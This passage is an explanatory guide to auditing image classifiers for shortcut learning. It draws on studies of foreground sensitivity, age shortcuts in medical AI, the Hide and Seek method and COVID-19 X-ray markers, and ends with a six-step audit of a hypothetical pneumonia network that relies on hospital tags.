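Here ā is the average of the two accuracies, and the divisor is the largest gap possible for a model with that average. RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. A model with accuracies of 80% and 60% has an RFS of 0.33. One with 95% and 85% has a smaller gap but a higher RFS, 0.5, because its gap could have been at most 20 points.

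All the models were more than 90% accurate on clean images, but their relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) differed widely. ResNets trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training) had the lowest RFS. Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew stronger, while ResNets hardly changed. Models often lost more accuracy from noise around a ship than from noise on the ship itself.

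Moayeri and colleagues also measured how well Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects. The average overlap was similar across models despite large differences in RFS, so the maps alone would not have revealed those differences. The researchers didn't test Score-CAM or any saliency method other than Grad-CAM. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so their ranking is mainly of historical interest.

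Background noise can also mislead, because it may lower a network's accuracy even if the network uses nothing the background normally shows. The researchers therefore also replaced backgrounds with grey. The adversarially trained ResNets again lost a lot of accuracy, as did SimCLR, which had learned its features without class labels. When the researchers trained a new final layer on the grey-background images, only the transformers did as well as before. This suggests that the other networks didn't lose accuracy only because grey backgrounds were unfamiliar.

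Hiding single parts of an object, such as wheels or ears, usually lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The parts may matter more than this suggests, since the networks could still use the rest of the object.

### Comparing accuracy between groups

An auditor can compare groups of test images without editing them, by sorting the images by label and by whether they have the cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a bird classifier that relies on the background and therefore struggles with landbirds in front of water.

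For the hospital group's network, the results on 2,000 new X-rays might be:

| Group | X-rays | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, tag | 800 | 99% |
| Pneumonia, no tag | 200 | 60% |
| No pneumonia, tag | 50 | 10% |
| No pneumonia, no tag | 950 | 96% |

The model's overall accuracy is 91%, but it does badly on two groups. The smallest group has only 50 X-rays, so the model's true accuracy on it could be from about 3% to 22%.

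The table shows which patients the errors affect, but not what causes the errors. Tagged patients come from the hospital with the sickest patients, whose pneumonia may be easier to see. To measure the tag's effect separately, the auditor can remove the tags from the tagged positive X-rays. If accuracy falls from 99% to 85%, the tag accounts for 14 points of the 39-point gap between the two pneumonia groups. The other 25 could come from milder disease in the untagged group or from other signs of which hospital took the X-ray.

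### Making the cue more or less available in training

Developers can also vary how well a cue predicts the label in the training data, retrain the network and see what changes, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia rates at two institutions. This works even for cues that nobody can paste onto an image, such as a patient's age. But it requires the training data and many training runs, and it tests the training procedure rather than a particular trained network.

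Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, instead varied what the network learned about age. Their networks detected fluid around the lungs and had a second output that predicted the patient's age. A training setting made each network either keep or discard information about age. The team trained 125 networks, using five random seeds for each of 25 values of this setting.

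They then froze each network and trained a simple predictor to estimate age from its last internal values. A large prediction error meant that the network held little information about age. They measured unfairness as how much each network's error rates varied with age. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those with less age information should be fairer, so age-prediction error should correlate negatively with unfairness.

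| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |

Networks that held similar amounts of age information could differ greatly in fairness. When the age predictor's error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the balanced networks and 47% in the biased ones. So finding information about a cue in a network doesn't show that the network uses the cue.

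Brown and colleagues also tested a skin classifier that was much worse at detecting acne in older patients. Acne patients in the training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, which made a shortcut seem likely. The correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant, so they concluded that shortcut learning didn't appear to be the main cause. That conclusion is uncertain, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut for the original X-rays.

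Shortcut testing needs a label for the attribute, and it detects a shortcut without measuring its strength. Brown and colleagues define "shortcut" more narrowly than usual, as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

### Checking an explanation against measured reliance

The same kind of training experiment can test an explanation method. Tokas and colleagues' method, Hide and Seek, estimates how much a model relies on a concept described in words, such as "smiling". A separate model trained on images and text finds 50 pictures that show the concept and locates it in each one. Hide and Seek then hides that region and records the change in the class probability.

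Hide and Seek's scores agreed better with the researchers' reference scores than did those of TCAV and PCBM, which imitates the model with a simpler one built from concepts. But the reference scores also came from hiding regions, which could favour Hide and Seek, so Tokas and colleagues ran a separate experiment with a planted shortcut. They put a coloured block on 0% to 100% of the training images, using a different colour for each class, and trained a network at each rate. To measure reliance on the block, they compared each network's accuracy with and without it.

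As the networks came to rely on the block, ordinary concepts should have mattered less. Hide and Seek's scores followed this pattern, with correlations of 0.85 on portraits and 0.82 on everyday scenes. TCAV showed no significant relationship, and two of the three versions of PCBM had a positive correlation on one dataset and a negative one on the other.

This is good evidence that Hide and Seek responds to a real change in reliance. However, the experiment measured only how much the importance of other concepts declined, so it doesn't show that the method would have identified the block. It also included no saliency maps. To test Score-CAM, researchers could train networks with tags on different shares of the positive X-rays and check whether the share of the map that falls on the tag rises with the effect of removing the tag.

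Hide and Seek can't test cues without a location, such as lighting.

### How DeGrave and colleagues combined the tests

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this setup with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH.

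They first tested their networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain and reported that half of the predictive performance disappeared. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the two sources defined a positive case probably didn't explain it. The test didn't show which cues were responsible.

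The researchers then used saliency maps to look for parts of the image the model might be using. They made the maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that compares the image with many reference images instead of one. The maps highlighted the laterality markers, the bottom corners, the diaphragm and sometimes the lungs.

Next, they trained another set of networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs, as real disease would, but they also altered the markers and the brightness of the image borders, which confirmed that the two sources differed in these ways. The COVID-19 detectors reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so they were using at least some of the altered features, but the test didn't show which ones.

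Swapping markers between X-rays provided the direct evidence. In the pair with reported figures, giving the negative image the positive image's marker multiplied its predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The reverse swap divided the positive image's odds by about 280. According to the reported p-values, only four of 1,000 random patches raised the odds more than the marker did, and none lowered them more than the reverse swap did. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they don't give the average effect.

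DeGrave and colleagues also found that a good result at a new hospital wouldn't have ruled out shortcuts. The difference in patient positioning existed in both datasets, so a network could rely on it and still do well on the external test. They inferred from their other results, without measuring it directly, that only a minority of their networks' performance came from recognising the disease.

### An audit of the hospital group's network

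An auditor could combine these tests in six steps:

1. **Look for suspects.** The auditor makes Score-CAM maps for "pneumonia" on 60 randomly chosen X-rays. Suppose 25 of them have a tag and 19 of those maps peak over it. The auditor may say that Score-CAM often highlights the tag with these settings, but not yet that the network relies on it. Since maps can miss cues, the auditor should also look elsewhere. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) mentions chest drains, laterality markers and rulers as artefacts that medical models have relied on. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers software for checking X-ray collections before training. For cues without a location, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used specially trained networks to test whether sharpness or contrast predicted the label. They did in one public COVID-19 collection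 but not in three others that medical professionals had curated.

2. **Write down a hypothesis and a measure.** For example: "Adding a tag changes 'no pneumonia' to 'pneumonia' at least 20 percentage points more often than adding a plain rectangle does." The auditor also counts the tags in the training data. The count supports the claim that a shortcut was available, but not that the network learned it.

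3. **Change the cue.** The auditor measures the spurious score on X-rays that weren't used in step 1. Suppose the tag changes 360 of 400 answers, as in the earlier example, and the rectangle only 12, a difference of 87 points. The auditor may now say that this network relies on the tag in X-rays like these. If the difference had been close to zero, the auditor could say only that adding a tag had little effect on these images.

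4. **Compare the groups.** With the figures from the earlier table, the auditor may say that the network misses 40% of pneumonia cases without a tag and gives false alarms for about 90% of healthy patients with one. Step 3 makes the tag a likely cause of those false alarms, though these patients may also differ in other ways.

5. **Repeat the test over seeds.** To find out whether painting over the corner helps, the group trains several matched pairs of networks and repeats steps 3 and 4 on each network. If the paired differences are consistently large, the auditor may say that the painting reduces reliance on the tag for networks trained this way. The comparison should use the measured effects and not just the maps, because training can change a model's maps without changing its predictions.

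6. **Report everything.** The report should include every cue, fill, group and seed, along with the tests that found nothing. An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant cues at the 5% significance level should expect about one false positive, and readers can't allow for this if they see only the positive result. The final claim should name the network, the hospitals and the cues tested. A hospital with different equipment would need to repeat at least steps 3 and 4 on its own X-rays.
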